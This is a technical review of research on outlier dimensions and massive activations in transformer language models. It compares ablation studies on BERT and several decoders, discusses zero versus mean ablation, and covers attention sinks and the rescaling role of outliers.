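Studies that select different dimensions can reach opposite conclusions about what outlier dimensions do. Puccetti and colleagues removed outlier dimensions from BERT and found that it predicted frequent words more often. Macocco and colleagues removed them from eight newer models and found that most predicted frequent words less often. BERT is an encoder, which fills in hidden words using the text on both sides, while the newer models are decoders, which predict the next word from the text before it. Macocco and colleagues suggested that the type of model and the criteria for choosing dimensions may explain the conflict.

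### BERT without dimensions 308 and 381

Puccetti and colleagues set a dimension's $\gamma$ and $\beta$ to zero in the output LayerNorm of all 12 layers, a total of 24 parameters per dimension. This makes the dimension zero in every layer's output. They did this for dimensions 308 and 381, which have extreme LayerNorm weights and whose removal sharply lowers accuracy on MNLI.

They then hid 15% of the tokens in 200,000 Wikipedia sentences and compared how often each token was the right answer with how often BERT predicted it. Without the two dimensions, BERT predicted common tokens more often and rare ones less often. RoBERTa behaved similarly, although the only change they point to there is in one token, the end-of-text marker. They present these results in scatter plots with no slope, correlation or count, so the size of the effect is unknown. They also sorted BERT's predictions by part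 of speech. Without dimension 381, BERT predicted more nouns and punctuation, while removing 308 alone changed little. The increase in punctuation fits a shift towards common tokens more clearly than the increase in nouns does.

Their title says that outliers are "driven by frequency", but the main evidence for that claim is another measurement, made on the tokens BERT reads rather than the ones it predicts. In each layer, they correlated each outlier dimension's value at a token with the token's frequency in a corpus similar to BERT's training data. The highest correlation was about 0.5, so frequency accounts for at most about a quarter of the variation in those values.

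For dimension 381, the correlation peaks in layers 4–6, which is also where removing the dimension from a single layer does the most damage. The correlation for dimension 308 is strong in the early layers and then fades, while the damage from removing it grows towards the last layers, so its role in those late layers has little to do with how common the input token is.

Both dimensions also affect attention. In many BERT heads, nearly every token attends to the same few tokens, usually special markers or punctuation, which appear as vertical stripes in a plot of the attention weights. In an example from layer 10, the stripes vanished when Puccetti and colleagues removed the two dimensions. Across 1,500 sequences, tokens with larger values in these dimensions tended to receive more attention in most layers, while randomly chosen dimensions showed no such relation. Puccetti and colleagues hypothesize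 that removing the two dimensions makes BERT worse because its heads can no longer focus on the special tokens.

To test whether frequency causes outliers, they trained three BERT-medium models on differently prepared text. The first model's text had a separator marker after every sentence. The second's had one only every 256 tokens, about a tenth as many. For the third, they replaced about half the occurrences of common tokens with random rare ones. The table shows accuracy on MNLI.

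| Training text | Full model | Without its most damaging outlier | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marker after every sentence | 79.6% | 66.9% | 12.7 points |
| Marker every 256 tokens | 79.2% | 47.4% | 31.8 points |
| Common tokens partly replaced | 76.8% | 74.4% | 2.4 points |

The last row supports a role for frequency, but random replacements also corrupt the text, and Puccetti and colleagues acknowledge that the smaller loss could partly reflect a worse model. The middle row doesn't fit a simple frequency explanation well, because making the most common marker ten times rarer made the outlier more damaging. The outliers in their image model are also hard to explain this way, because image patches have no word frequency.

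### Eight decoders without their last-layer outliers

Macocco and colleagues gave each model 50,000 Wikipedia passages of 100 words each and had it predict the first token of the next word. They identified the last layer's outlier dimensions with their top-1% median rule and set them to zero in that layer only.

The slope in the table describes how a token's number of predictions rises with its frequency in the corpus, both on logarithmic scales. A token ten times as common as another gets about 22 times as many predictions at a slope of 1.35, and about 5.5 times as many at 0.74.

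| Model | Outlier dimensions | Accuracy (%), before → after removal | Distinct tokens predicted, before → after | Distinct tokens using only the outliers | Slope, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| pythia-12b | 36 | 43.0 → 34.3 | 7,504 → 11,116 | 195 | 1.35 → 0.74 |
| mistral-7b | 28 | 46.6 → 41.9 | 6,334 → 7,098 | 712 | 1.23 → 1.06 |
| llama-8b | 12 | 49.2 → 41.8 | 8,034 → 12,030 | 150 | 1.26 → 0.86 |
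| olmo2-13b | 24 | 52.1 → 41.0 | 8,317 → 13,320 | 655 | 1.24 → 0.64 |
| qwen-14b | 38 | 49.9 → 32.2 | 8,171 → 11,233 | 710 | 1.22 → 0.95 |
| opt-13b | 4 | 42.7 → 42.5 | 7,911 → 9,026 | 85 | 1.34 → 1.25 |
| gemma-9b | 6 | 48.4 → 48.0 | 8,229 → 8,539 | 79 | 1.30 → 1.26 |
| stable-12b | 23 | 49.4 → 30.2 | 8,029 → 1,821 | 96 | 1.27 → 1.72 |

In the first five models, removing the outlier dimensions lowered accuracy, spread the predictions over more tokens and flattened the slope. Removing the same number of random dimensions never changed accuracy by more than 0.1 points.

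Macocco and colleagues also ran the reverse experiment, keeping only the 36 outlier dimensions of pythia-12b and setting the other 5,084 to zero. The model then predicted only 195 different tokens across 50,000 passages, choosing "the" in 15,272 of them and "a" in another 5,015. Its accuracy was 4.7%, because those two words are the correct answer in 7.5% of cases. When 36 random dimensions were kept instead, the model predicted about 7,250 different tokens and its accuracy was below 0.1%.

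### How the outliers favour frequent words

A decoder scores each token $t$ in its vocabulary by multiplying the last-layer activations $c_i$ by the token's row $u_{t,i}$ in the unembedding matrix. The score, or logit, splits exactly into a part from the outlier dimensions $O$ and a part from the rest:

$$\mathrm{logit}_t = \sum_{i \in O} c_i\,u_{t,i} + \sum_{i \notin O} c_i\,u_{t,i}$$

In the outlier dimensions, the matrix entries tend to correlate with word frequency, positively in some dimensions and negatively in others. Because the activations there are large for most inputs, these dimensions raise the logits of common words almost regardless of context. In pythia-12b, they add about 5 to the logit of "the", which multiplies its odds relative to a word whose logit they don't change by $e^5$, or about 148.

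Macocco and colleagues considered two ways the model could still predict rarer words. The outlier dimensions could work against "the" when it doesn't fit, or the other dimensions could outweigh them. They looked at passages where pythia-12b predicts "States", a word it predicts equally often with and without the outliers. In these passages, the outlier dimensions still favour "the" about as much as they do when the model predicts "the". The model predicts "States" because the other dimensions add more to its score. The outliers therefore act like a constant term in favour of common words.

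That constant has several sources. In pythia-12b, 20 of the 39 dimensions with extreme biases in the final LayerNorm are also outlier dimensions, compared with about 0.3 expected by chance. Many of the dimensions that the last MLP layer writes to most strongly are outliers too. The preference for frequent words appears earlier in training than the outliers. The model has one outlier dimension at step 500 and 38 by step 4,000. At step 500, removing that one dimension has little effect, yet the model already overpredicts words such as "the" and "of". So a model can evidently favour frequent words without concentrating that preference in a few dimensions.

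### What differs between the studies

| | Puccetti and colleagues | Macocco and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Encoders (BERT-base, RoBERTa-base) | Eight decoders with 7 to 14 billion parameters |
| Selection rule | Extreme LayerNorm weights and damage on MNLI | Median activation in the last layer |
| Dimensions removed | 2 of 768 | 4 to 38 of 3,584 to 5,120 |
| Place of removal | Output of every layer | Last layer only |
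| Frequency correlated with activations | That of the input token | That of the predicted token |
| Evidence on predicted words | Scatter plots | Slopes, correlations and token counts |

The choice between input and output frequency affects the correlations, but it can't explain the contradiction, because for the disputed result both teams counted the tokens that the models predicted.

The difference in selection rules is a weaker explanation than it seems, because the two rules can select the same dimensions. An extreme LayerNorm bias moves a dimension's mean away from zero, so BERT's dimensions 308 and 381 might well pass the median rule. In pythia-12b, more than half of the dimensions that pass the median rule also have an extreme final bias. Nobody seems to have applied both rules to the same model and compared the predicted words, so it is unclear how much the choice of rule matters.

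Where the dimensions are removed looks more important. In the decoders, Macocco and colleagues changed only the numbers that the model multiplies by the unembedding matrix, so no later layer received an altered input. Puccetti and colleagues changed the input to every layer after the first, which also changed the attention patterns. When they removed dimension 308 from one layer at a time, the damage grew with depth until the last layer, where the loss was lower. They suggest this may be because no later layer was affected. Some of the damage in BERT therefore probably comes from the altered input to later layers. In six of the eight decoders, removal lowered accuracy by between 5 and 19 points without any such effect.

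### Removing the bias or damaging the context

Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2023), in *Transformer Language Models Handle Word Frequency in Prediction Head*, offer a possible reason. The prediction head is the part of the model that turns the last hidden state $x$ into probabilities. GPT-2 and BERT do this differently:

$$p_{\text{GPT-2}} = \mathrm{softmax}\big(\mathrm{LN}(x)\,W\big), \qquad p_{\text{BERT}} = \mathrm{softmax}\big(\mathrm{LN}(\mathrm{GELU}(xA + a))\,W + b\big)$$

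$W$ contains the word embeddings, $A$ is a full matrix, $a$ and $b$ are biases, and GELU is a nonlinear function applied to each entry. In BERT, $A$ mixes all 768 dimensions before the model multiplies the result by $W$. So a large value in dimension 308 of $x$ doesn't multiply dimension 308 of each word embedding, whereas in a decoder it would.

Kobayashi and colleagues removed the bias of the LayerNorm inside the head from BERT and GPT-2. Both models then predicted fewer frequent words and more rare ones. The gap between the average prediction and the word frequencies of the training text, measured by KL divergence (0 means that the two match), rose from 0.20 to 0.39 in BERT-base and from 0.14 to 0.83 in GPT-2 small, but only to 0.17 in the largest GPT-2. Removing the bias can therefore shift an encoder's predictions in the same direction as a decoder's. In BERT-base, the vectors just before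 this bias is added had an average absolute cosine similarity of only 0.08 with it, compared with about 0.03 for random vectors of that width. Most of BERT's preference for frequent words thus seems to enter after the last encoder layer.

Puccetti and colleagues didn't change the model's head. The 24 parameters they changed for each dimension were all in the 12 layers, two per layer. This damaged BERT's information about the context but kept the bias that favours common words. In the decoders, Macocco and colleagues did roughly the reverse, damaging the bias but keeping the information about the context.

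The two removals can have opposite effects. Suppose a fixed bias adds 5 to the logit of "the", while the context adds 8 to the logit of "States". The model predicts "States" by a margin of 3. Removing the bias increases that margin to 8. But if damage to earlier layers cuts the context's contribution from 8 to 4 and leaves the bias intact, the model predicts "the" by a margin of 1.

More recent work supports the idea that models fall back on common words when context fails them. Liu, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *The Direction of Ignorance*, found a single direction in the unembedding matrix that closely reproduces word frequencies in Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Pythia models. The size $\lambda$ of a prediction's component along that direction gives

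$$p(\text{word} \mid \text{context}) \propto p_{\text{frequency}}(\text{word})^{\lambda} \cdot L_{\text{context}}(\text{word})$$

When $\lambda = 0$, the general frequency of a word has no influence, and its influence grows with $\lambda$. As coherent text accumulated, $\lambda$ fell, but it stayed high when the tokens were in random order. When Liu and colleagues joined two unrelated articles, $\lambda$ jumped at the join and then fell again. These experiments changed the input text, not the hidden states, and included no encoders such as BERT, so they make the explanation for BERT plausible but don't test it.

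### Three decoders that break the pattern

Differences in definition and model type cannot fully explain the disagreement, because Macocco and colleagues got different results within their own study. All eight of their models are decoders, and they applied the same selection rule and the same kind of removal to each.

In stable-12b, removing the outlier dimensions raised the slope from 1.27 to 1.72 and cut the number of distinct tokens by 77%, the same direction of change that Puccetti and colleagues report for BERT. Accuracy also fell more than in any of the other seven models. With only the outliers left, the median probability of the correct token was far lower than random guessing would give. Perhaps the outliers in this model strongly raise the probability of unsuitable tokens and the other dimensions offset this, so removing either group makes predictions worse. The rank correlation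 between corpus frequency and predictions only fell from 0.71 to 0.70, so the change is mainly in how strongly predictions are skewed towards common tokens, not in the order of those tokens.

In opt-13b and gemma-9b, removing the outlier dimensions had almost no effect on accuracy and lowered the slope only slightly. The outlier activations are large, but their contributions to the logits add up to nearly zero. Macocco and colleagues suggest that these dimensions may have another function, perhaps similar to that of massive activations.

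Qiu's *On the Functional Role of Outliers in Large Language Models* proposes that a few persistently large dimensions shrink all the others during normalization, because they increase the number by which the model divides the whole vector. This would fit these findings. Zeroing the outliers after the final normalization, as the logit formula implies Macocco and colleagues did, would not undo the effect, because the division has already happened. Removing the same dimensions just before the normalization would test whether they have this function.

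The two models also differ from the other six in using the same matrix for input embeddings and unembedding. A frequency pattern concentrated in a few columns of that matrix would also enter the model with every input word, so training might discourage it. But BERT and GPT-2 also share the matrix, and both have a frequency bias in the head, so sharing might keep the bias from concentrating in a few dimensions without preventing it. This is a guess, because only two of the eight models share the matrix.

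### Experiments that would separate the causes

The most informative experiment would remove outlier dimensions at two places in both an encoder and a decoder and measure the slope after each removal. The table shows what two explanations predict.

| Removal | If the type of model sets the direction | If the place of removal does |
|---|---|---|
| BERT, every layer | More frequent words (observed) | More |
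| BERT, just before the unembedding | More | Fewer |
| pythia-12b, every layer | Fewer | More |
| pythia-12b, just before the unembedding | Fewer (observed) | Fewer |

Kobayashi and colleagues' result largely fills the second row and favours the place of removal as the explanation, although they removed a whole bias vector rather than a few outlier dimensions. The important missing result is in the third row. Repeating all four removals with dimensions chosen by each rule would show how much the definition contributes. Another control should damage the context equally by other means, such as adding noise to ordinary dimensions. If that also made BERT predict common words more often, its original result would be little evidence about outliers in particular.

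Stable-12b fits neither column, so the place of removal can't be the only factor. One could use a simpler measurement for all eight decoders by calculating the outlier dimensions' average contribution to each vocabulary word's logit, then correlating that contribution with the word's log frequency. The correlation should be clearly positive in pythia-12b. If it were negative in stable-12b, that would explain why removing the outliers has the opposite effect in that model.

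No later study seems to have run the full comparison. *On the Analysis and Distillation of Emergent Outlier Properties* (2025) covers BERT, GPT-2 and the encoder-decoder model T5, and reports that outlier dimensions contribute more than other dimensions to zero-shot performance. That measure can show how much a dimension matters, but not whether removing it makes a model predict "the" more or less often.

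## Whether outlier dimensions matter to the model

Different papers have described outlier dimensions as indispensable, nearly irrelevant to a model's predictions, or a place where models store knowledge of a task, based on experiments that have little in common.

| Study | What the researchers did | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kovaleva and colleagues | Zeroed two dimensions in every layer of BERT-base | Scores on GLUE tasks | Losses of up to 44 points |
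| Dettmers and colleagues | Zeroed at most seven dimensions | Perplexity | Rise of 600–1,000% |
| Timkey and van Schijndel | Zeroed one dimension in one late layer | Change in predicted probabilities | Very little from the rogue dimensions of GPT-2 and XLNet |
| Sun and colleagues | Set massive activations to zero or to their mean, in one layer | Perplexity and accuracy | Collapse with zero, no change with the mean |
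| Rudman and colleagues | Classified sentences by a single dimension, removing nothing | Accuracy | Average drop of 2.85% in GPT-2 and 16.33% in BERT |

### How much damage zeroing does

Kovaleva and colleagues fine-tuned BERT-base on GLUE, a set of English language-understanding tasks. They then set the LayerNorm weights of dimensions 308 and 381 to zero in all 12 layers. In another experiment, they zeroed the same weights before fine-tuning. The table gives the changes in score, in points.

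| Task | Full model | Without 308 | Without 381 | Without both | Both zeroed before fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MRPC | 87.2 | −10.5 | −4.6 | −8.6 | −1.1 |
| STS-B | 88.8 | −23.4 | −4.4 | −44.1 | −1.6 |
| MNLI | 84.1 | −2.2 | −13.7 | −27.9 | −1.4 |
| CoLA | 56.8 | −2.2 | −22.2 | −32.3 | −2.9 |
| SST-2 | 92.5 | −0.6 | −3.4 | −20.8 | −1.7 |
| QQP | 89.8 | −1.0 | −10.8 | −13.0 | −0.7 |
| QNLI | 90.6 | −1.9 | −7.3 | −12.2 | −2.3 |
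| RTE | 61.7 | −7.2 | −5.0 | −10.0 | −0.7 |

The 44-point loss is on STS-B, where the model rates how similar two sentences are and the score is a correlation, not an accuracy. When the average includes the paper's second version of MNLI, removing both dimensions after fine-tuning lowers it by 21.8 points, and removing them before fine-tuning lowers it by 1.5 (the paper's text gives 1.1). Removing random pairs of ordinary dimensions after fine-tuning never lowered scores by more than 1.1 points.

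The losses from removing the two dimensions aren't additive. On SST-2, a sentiment task, removing them separately lowers the score by 0.6 and 3.4 points, but removing both lowers it by 20.8, so BERT apparently still works without either one as long as it has the other. On MRPC, removing both lowers the score slightly less than removing 308 alone.

When the two dimensions were zeroed before fine-tuning, they probably did not just grow back. MRPC has about 3,700 training examples, so four epochs with batches of 64 take about 230 steps. At a learning rate of 0.00005, Adam (the usual optimizer) can move a weight by only about 0.01 in that time, while LayerNorm scales are typically around 1. BERT's other weights must have adapted instead. A model can therefore learn the tasks without these dimensions, even though a model fine-tuned with them depends on them.

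Dettmers and colleagues tested how zeroing the outlier features affects attention and predictions. For attention, they zeroed the features before one layer's attention projections at a time and passed unaltered values on to the next layer, so that errors could not build up. The largest attention weight fell from about 40% on average to about 20%. For predictions, they let the altered values run through the whole model, and perplexity rose by 600–1,000%. Removing seven random dimensions instead raised it by 0.1%.

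That rise of 600–1,000% multiplies perplexity by 7 to 11, about the same as the damage to BERT-base. Removing both outliers raised BERT-base's loss on hidden words by 2.23, and because perplexity is the exponential of the loss, this multiplies perplexity by $e^{2.23}$, or about 9. The same calculation gives a factor of 2 for BERT-small and 350 for RoBERTa. In GPT-2, removing the most damaging dimension raised the loss only from 3.0 to 3.2, but removing six dimensions multiplied perplexity by more than 300. How fragile a model looks therefore depends a lot on how many dimensions researchers remove.

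Seven random dimensions are also a weak control, because they account for only a tiny part of the vector's length. Comparing outliers with them shows that outliers matter more than typical dimensions, but not why. A better control would disturb the vector by the same amount in some other direction.

### Zero is not a neutral value

*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out that replacing an activation with zero is arbitrary, since there is no reason to expect zero to be its neutral state. The most common alternative is mean ablation, which replaces the activation with its average. Other methods use the activation's value on a different input, or the constant that damages the model least.

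A short calculation shows how much the choice matters. Suppose a dimension has mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, and the next matrix multiplies it by the column $w_j$. The average squared change in the matrix's output is

$$\text{zero ablation: } \|w_j\|^2(\mu^2+\sigma^2), \qquad \text{mean ablation: } \|w_j\|^2\sigma^2$$

Zeroing a dimension with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ causes a mean squared change of $\mu^2 + \sigma^2$, while mean ablation, which replaces each value with the mean, causes a change of only $\sigma^2$. With a mean of −40 and a standard deviation of 7, zeroing causes about 34 times as much change. Only the $\sigma^2$ term reflects variation across inputs. Zeroing a dimension with a constant, large value can therefore severely damage a model's performance even though the dimension carries no information about the text. Deleting a large bias from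 one of the model's layers can have the same effect.

Setting a unit to zero and setting it to its mean should give similar results if the mean is near zero. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) ablated small groups of units involved in grammar and compared the losses under both methods. The losses had a correlation of at least 0.988 in Llama, Falcon, Phi, DeepSeek and Mistral models, whose mean activations are close to zero, but only 0.541 in GPT-2, whose means are often far from zero. Large constant dimensions have means especially far from zero, so the choice of method should matter even more for them.

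Sun and colleagues made this comparison for massive activations by changing their values once, in the output of the layer where these activations first appear, and letting the rest of the model run normally. Accuracy is the average over five question-answering tasks.

| | LLaMA2-7B perplexity (WikiText) | LLaMA2-7B accuracy | LLaMA2-13B perplexity (WikiText) | LLaMA2-13B accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
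| Original | 5.47 | 68.95% | 4.88 | 71.94% |
| Set to zero | Infinite | 36.75% | 5,729 | 37.50% |
| Set to mean | 5.47 | 68.94% | 4.88 | 71.92% |

Random guessing would score about 40% on these tasks, so zeroing at most four activations reduces the 7B model to chance. Zeroing the same number of ordinary activations had no effect. The mean ablation, which replaces each large value with its average, shows that the model needs large values at those positions but doesn't need them to differ between texts.

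The average has to come from the same position, though. In a text of 4,096 tokens, a dimension with values of 2,557 and 802 at two tokens and ordinary values elsewhere averages only about 0.8. Putting 0.8 at the first token would do nearly the same damage as putting zero there. A study that used each dimension's average over all tokens could wrongly conclude that the spike carries information about the text.

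The differences between texts are large in absolute terms, so it is less obvious why they don't matter. In LLaMA2-7B, the largest massive activation has a mean of 2,556.8 and a standard deviation of 141.0, and the second largest has a mean of −1,507.0 and a standard deviation of 83.0. Ordinary values have standard deviations of around 0.5. For both massive activations, the standard deviation is 5.5% of the mean's magnitude. If the two grow and shrink together, normalization removes most of the variation, because it divides both by a length that grows with them.

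Zeroing outlier dimensions also changes the other dimensions, because RMSNorm divides the whole vector by its root mean square. Suppose the first token's vector has 4,096 dimensions, two with values of 2,622 and 1,547 and the rest with a root mean square of 0.6. RMSNorm divides this vector by about 48. If the two large values are set to zero, it divides by about 0.6, so the next layer receives the other 4,094 values about 80 times as large as before.

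### Attention sinks

The enlarged values matter because of attention sinks, tokens that receive a large share of attention from nearly every other token regardless of the text. Sun and colleagues found that from layer 3 of LLaMA2-7B onwards, right after massive activations appear, attention concentrates on the tokens that have them.

*The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* explains how massive activations turn a token into an attention sink. Normalization makes tokens with massive activations nearly identical, so their keys are almost the same in every text. The token becomes a sink in certain heads because their queries match this fixed key better than they match ordinary keys. Zeroing the massive activations replaces the fixed key with one based on the token's own content.

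A head's output at one token is a weighted sum of value vectors. If $s$ is the sink,

$$\mathrm{output} = p_s v_s + \sum_{i \neq s} p_i v_i$$

where the weights $p$ add up to 1. Sun and colleagues found that the part from the sink tokens is nearly identical at every token and very similar across texts, so it works as a bias added to the attention output. They then trained a small GPT-2 with an explicit learned key and value in every head. It performed as well as the standard model and had no massive activations. That doesn't hold for every model, since Owen and colleagues' one-billion-parameter LLaMA kept its massive activations after a similar change.

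Image models give similar results. Setting the two largest massive activations in the image model CLIP ViT-L to zero lowered accuracy considerably, while setting them to their means made almost no difference. Sun and colleagues also tested versions of the DINOv2 image model with four extra "register" tokens. Replacing all the register values in every layer with means changed accuracy by at most 0.2 points, although earlier researchers had suggested that registers collect information about the whole image.

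A large dimension that is constant across tokens can affect attention without making any single token special. It adds a fixed vector $a$ to every query and another, $b$, to every key. If $q'$ and $k'_t$ are the parts from the other dimensions, the attention score for token $t$ is

$$(q'+a)\cdot(k'_t+b) = q'\cdot k'_t + a\cdot k'_t + q'\cdot b + a\cdot b$$

The last two terms are the same for every token $t$, so softmax cancels them. The term $a\cdot k'_t$ remains and gives some tokens more attention than others, whatever the query. (In models that rotate queries and keys by position, this effect also depends on the distance between tokens.) Losing this term may partly explain why the largest attention weight halved when Dettmers and colleagues zeroed the outliers. The dimension could have this effect even if its value were the same for every input.

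### What a single dimension can classify

Rudman and colleagues tested whether the value of a single outlier dimension can predict the answer to a task. For each fine-tuned model, they took 500 sentence vectors from the training data and found the dimension with the highest variance. They tried thresholds up to 50 above and below that dimension's mean, in steps of 0.5, and applied the one that best separated the two answers to the validation data. The table shows averages over four random seeds, with drops given as percentages of the full model's accuracy.

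| Model | Full model, five tasks | One dimension, five tasks | Average drop | Drop on QNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 81.90% | 79.66% | 2.85% | 2.16% |
| ALBERT | 85.38% | 80.13% | 6.12% | 3.42% |
| Pythia-160M | 80.06% | 74.71% | 7.48% | 2.97% |
| Pythia-410M | 84.69% | 75.02% | 11.44% | 0.00% |
| Pythia-70M | 76.23% | 65.84% | 12.58% | 21.47% |
| BERT | 83.58% | 69.43% | 16.33% | 22.66% |
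| DistilBERT | 80.48% | 63.94% | 19.12% | 23.54% |
| RoBERTa | 88.17% | 71.21% | 19.23% | 35.67% |

The percentages make weak results look better than they are, because guessing alone achieves much of the full model's accuracy. On QNLI, where guessing scores about 50%, BERT falls from 90.1% to 69.7%, losing about half of its advantage over guessing. On MRPC, a single dimension of Pythia-160M scores 68.3%, about the same as always giving the more common answer, but the reported drop is only 8.4%.

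Still, one GPT-2 dimension scores 91.69% on SST-2, compared with 91.77% for the full model. A dimension with the same value for every sentence could not score this high, so this outlier clearly contains information about the input.

The experiment doesn't show that the model uses that dimension to reach its answer, although Rudman and colleagues write that its value "drives downstream model decisions". Fine-tuning on a yes-or-no task can encode the answer in many dimensions at once. In BERT, the fifth-largest outlier performs within 0.56% of the full model on QNLI, even though the largest does badly. If several dimensions encode the answer, removing one may not hurt performance. To show that the model relies on the dimension, researchers would have to replace its value with the average, or with its value for a sentence with the opposite answer.

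### What the selection rules make possible

A dimension has to vary between inputs to carry information about them. Rules based on values far from zero at most tokens, such as cosine contribution or a high median, tend to select dimensions that can act as biases. A variance rule applied to sentence vectors excludes any dimension that is the same for every sentence, however important. Rudman and colleagues used a variance rule, so they could find dimensions that hold the answer to a task but could hardly have found a constant bias.

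The selection rules don't fully settle whether outlier dimensions matter to the model. Sun and colleagues select massive activations by size alone and found afterwards that they were steady across texts. A dimension that varies little relative to its mean can still vary a lot in absolute terms. The most common outlier in Dettmers and colleagues' 6.7-billion-parameter model stays around −40 but probably varies more than ordinary dimensions do. That variation could carry information, but Dettmers and colleagues used only zero ablation, so their results can't show whether it does.

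A dimension with high variance isn't necessarily useful. Suppose a dimension averages 2 for one answer and −2 for the other, with a standard deviation of 1 in each group. Its variance is 5, and a threshold at zero classifies 97.7% of sentences correctly. Another dimension could have the same variance, and so pass the same variance rule, but have the same average for both answers. A threshold on that dimension would do no better than guessing.

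A single rule may give such different results across models because the most variable dimension separates the answers in GPT-2 but mostly varies for other reasons in BERT. Why the models differ in this way is unclear. Whether a model is an encoder or a decoder doesn't explain it, since the rule works well on ALBERT, an encoder, and badly on Pythia-70M, a decoder. The task also matters. The largest outlier in Pythia-410M matches the full model's performance on QNLI but falls 33.7% below it on RTE. Rudman and colleagues leave the cause open and warn against generalizing from one model to all others.

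### Differences in layers and measures

Timkey and van Schijndel tested whether the dimensions that dominate cosine similarity, which they call rogue dimensions, also dominate predictions. They zeroed one dimension at a time in one of the last four layers and measured how much the predicted probabilities changed, using KL divergence averaged over 10,000 predictions. In the final layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, removing the dominant dimensions hardly changed the predictions. The mismatch between a dimension's share of cosine similarity and its effect on predictions was smaller in BERT. They say that rogue dimensions often affect predictions more than other dimensions do, but not in proportion to their share of cosine similarity.

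This is compatible with the large losses in BERT, because Kovaleva and colleagues zeroed dimensions throughout the model. When they zeroed them only in BERT's last layer, they found almost no damage. By that layer, a dimension may already have had its effect through attention. They also found two dimensions in XLNet whose removal from every layer raised the loss from 5.2 to 8.4, although these need not be the ones that dominate cosine similarity.

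A huge value in a model's last layer can have no effect on its predictions. In XLNet, dimension 667 averages 180 in that layer, and the model multiplies it by a weight for each word in the vocabulary. If those weights are all equal, the dimension adds the same amount to every word's score, and softmax cancels it. The weights would have to be very close, because a difference of 0.01 between two words would change the ratio of their probabilities by a factor of $e^{1.8}$, or about 6. Cosine similarity doesn't take these weights into account, so it can't show whether a large value affects the prediction.

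Zeroing LayerNorm weights is also a milder edit in GPT-2 than in BERT, because GPT-2 normalizes only a copy of the residual stream. The edit removes the dimension from the input to any component that uses that copy, but not from the stream itself.

The choice of test can matter just as much. *Less is MoE* (2026) zeroed 12 dimensions inside the MLP blocks of Qwen1.5-MoE, rather than in the hidden state. Accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell from 35.9% to 0.8%, while most multiple-choice knowledge scores barely moved. The paper selected the dimensions by their estimated effect on the loss, but most also had unusually large activations, with the top nine between 23 and 450 times the typical size. Small errors can accumulate over GSM8K's long answers, whereas a multiple-choice test only compares the scores of answers that are already written. If each token had a 1% chance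 of ruining the solution, only 22% of 150-token answers would avoid such an error.

### Outliers as scaling factors

A constant dimension can do more than add a bias. In *A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks*, Qiu, Huang and colleagues (2026) report the experiments behind Qiu's proposal that outliers shrink everything else through normalization. They call a dimension that is large at most tokens a "residual sink", by analogy with attention sinks, and call the mechanism common to both "outlier-driven rescaling".

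RMSNorm fixes the sum of the squared values at the model's width, $d$, so a dimension that takes a share $p$ of this total leaves $d(1-p)$ for the others. At width 4,096, with ordinary values around 1, an outlier of 200 raises the root mean square from about 1 to 3.3, which shrinks every other value to 30% of what it would be without the outlier.

The outlier itself still reaches the next matrix as a value of about 61 unless its learned gain is small. Qiu and colleagues found gains as low as 0.006 for outlier dimensions, compared with an average of about 1. A gain of 0.006 turns 61 into 0.37, about the size of an ordinary value. The outlier then affects the next layer mainly by shrinking the other dimensions.

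Attention has the same structure. If the sink's value vector is close to zero, the output is approximately

$$(1-p_s)\sum_{i \neq s} \frac{p_i}{1-p_s}\, v_i$$

which is the weighted average of the other tokens, shrunk by a factor of $1-p_s$. A head can reduce its output at a given token by attending more to the sink. Sun and colleagues emphasize the constant that the sink adds, while Qiu and colleagues emphasize the shrinking. Both effects can occur in the same head, and the length of $v_s$ determines which is larger.

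Qiu and colleagues tested the idea by training models with two billion parameters on 120 billion tokens. Gated attention and gated normalization add learned multipliers that let the model scale its values without outliers. DyT, the squashing function that Owen and colleagues also tried in place of normalization, treats each value separately.

| Change | Largest activation | Final loss |
|---|---|---|
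| None | 6,000 | 1.964 |
| Clip values at 100 | – | Training failed |
| Clip values at 1,000 | 1,000 | 1.970 |
| Gated attention | 2,800 | 1.957 |
| Gated attention, clip values at 10 | 10 | 1.960 |
| Gated attention, learned vector before normalization | 640 | 1.954 |
| Gated attention and gated normalization | 430 | 1.951 |
| DyT | 73 | 2.216 |
| DyT with gates in both places | 53 | 1.969 |

The DyT models are the best evidence in the table. Without normalization, the outliers nearly disappeared but the loss rose sharply. Adding gates returned the loss almost to its original level without restoring the outliers, as one would expect if the gates served the same function as the outliers. The comparison is imperfect because plain DyT trained only at a much lower learning rate.

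A learned vector multiplies each dimension just before normalization, so a moderate value in the residual stream can be large by the time it is normalized. In a model with this vector, the largest activation fell from 2,800 to 640 and the loss improved slightly. A threshold applied to the residual stream might find fewer outliers in such a model even though the mechanism hasn't changed.

The clipping results are harder to interpret. With gated attention, the final loss rose by only 0.003 when no value could exceed 10, but this may not mean that residual sinks hardly matter. A pre-LN model can shrink its whole residual stream without changing its output, so it may have learned smaller ordinary values and kept a proportionally large outlier. Many of the differences in the table are also only a few thousandths, and the paper reports one final loss per setting.

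*Attention Sinks and Outliers in Attention Residuals* (2026) found that attention sinks and activation outliers both became stronger in a version of LLaMA-3.2-1B with a second normalized mixing step, which combines information across layers. This supports a link between normalization and outliers. The paper argues that such a step can force the model to concentrate its mixing weights on one place when the step should add very little.

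Vemula also argues that massive activations have a function. He gave models of 160 million and 290 million parameters a separate, protected stream for their output, and the outlier reappeared there. Pressure to keep that stream sparse made the outlier stronger. This shows that training keeps producing the outlier, but not that the model needs it, because an optimizer that favours single coordinates might produce it in any stream.

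### One channel in LLaDA-8B

*Layer Collapse in Diffusion Language Models* (Conzelmann, Catalan-Tatjer and Liu, 2026) describes the most extreme recent case, which occurs in LLaDA-8B. This diffusion language model starts from masked text and fills it in over many steps instead of writing from left to right. Its channel 3848 is very large at every token through the first half of the layers, and up to five times as large as the next outlier.

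In one study, removing one channel from one model reduced accuracy on a small subset of GSM8K from 83% to zero, and the model repeated the same word over and over. Removing channel 291, the largest in Llama-3.1-8B, lowered accuracy only from 83% to 79%. The two models have almost the same architecture.

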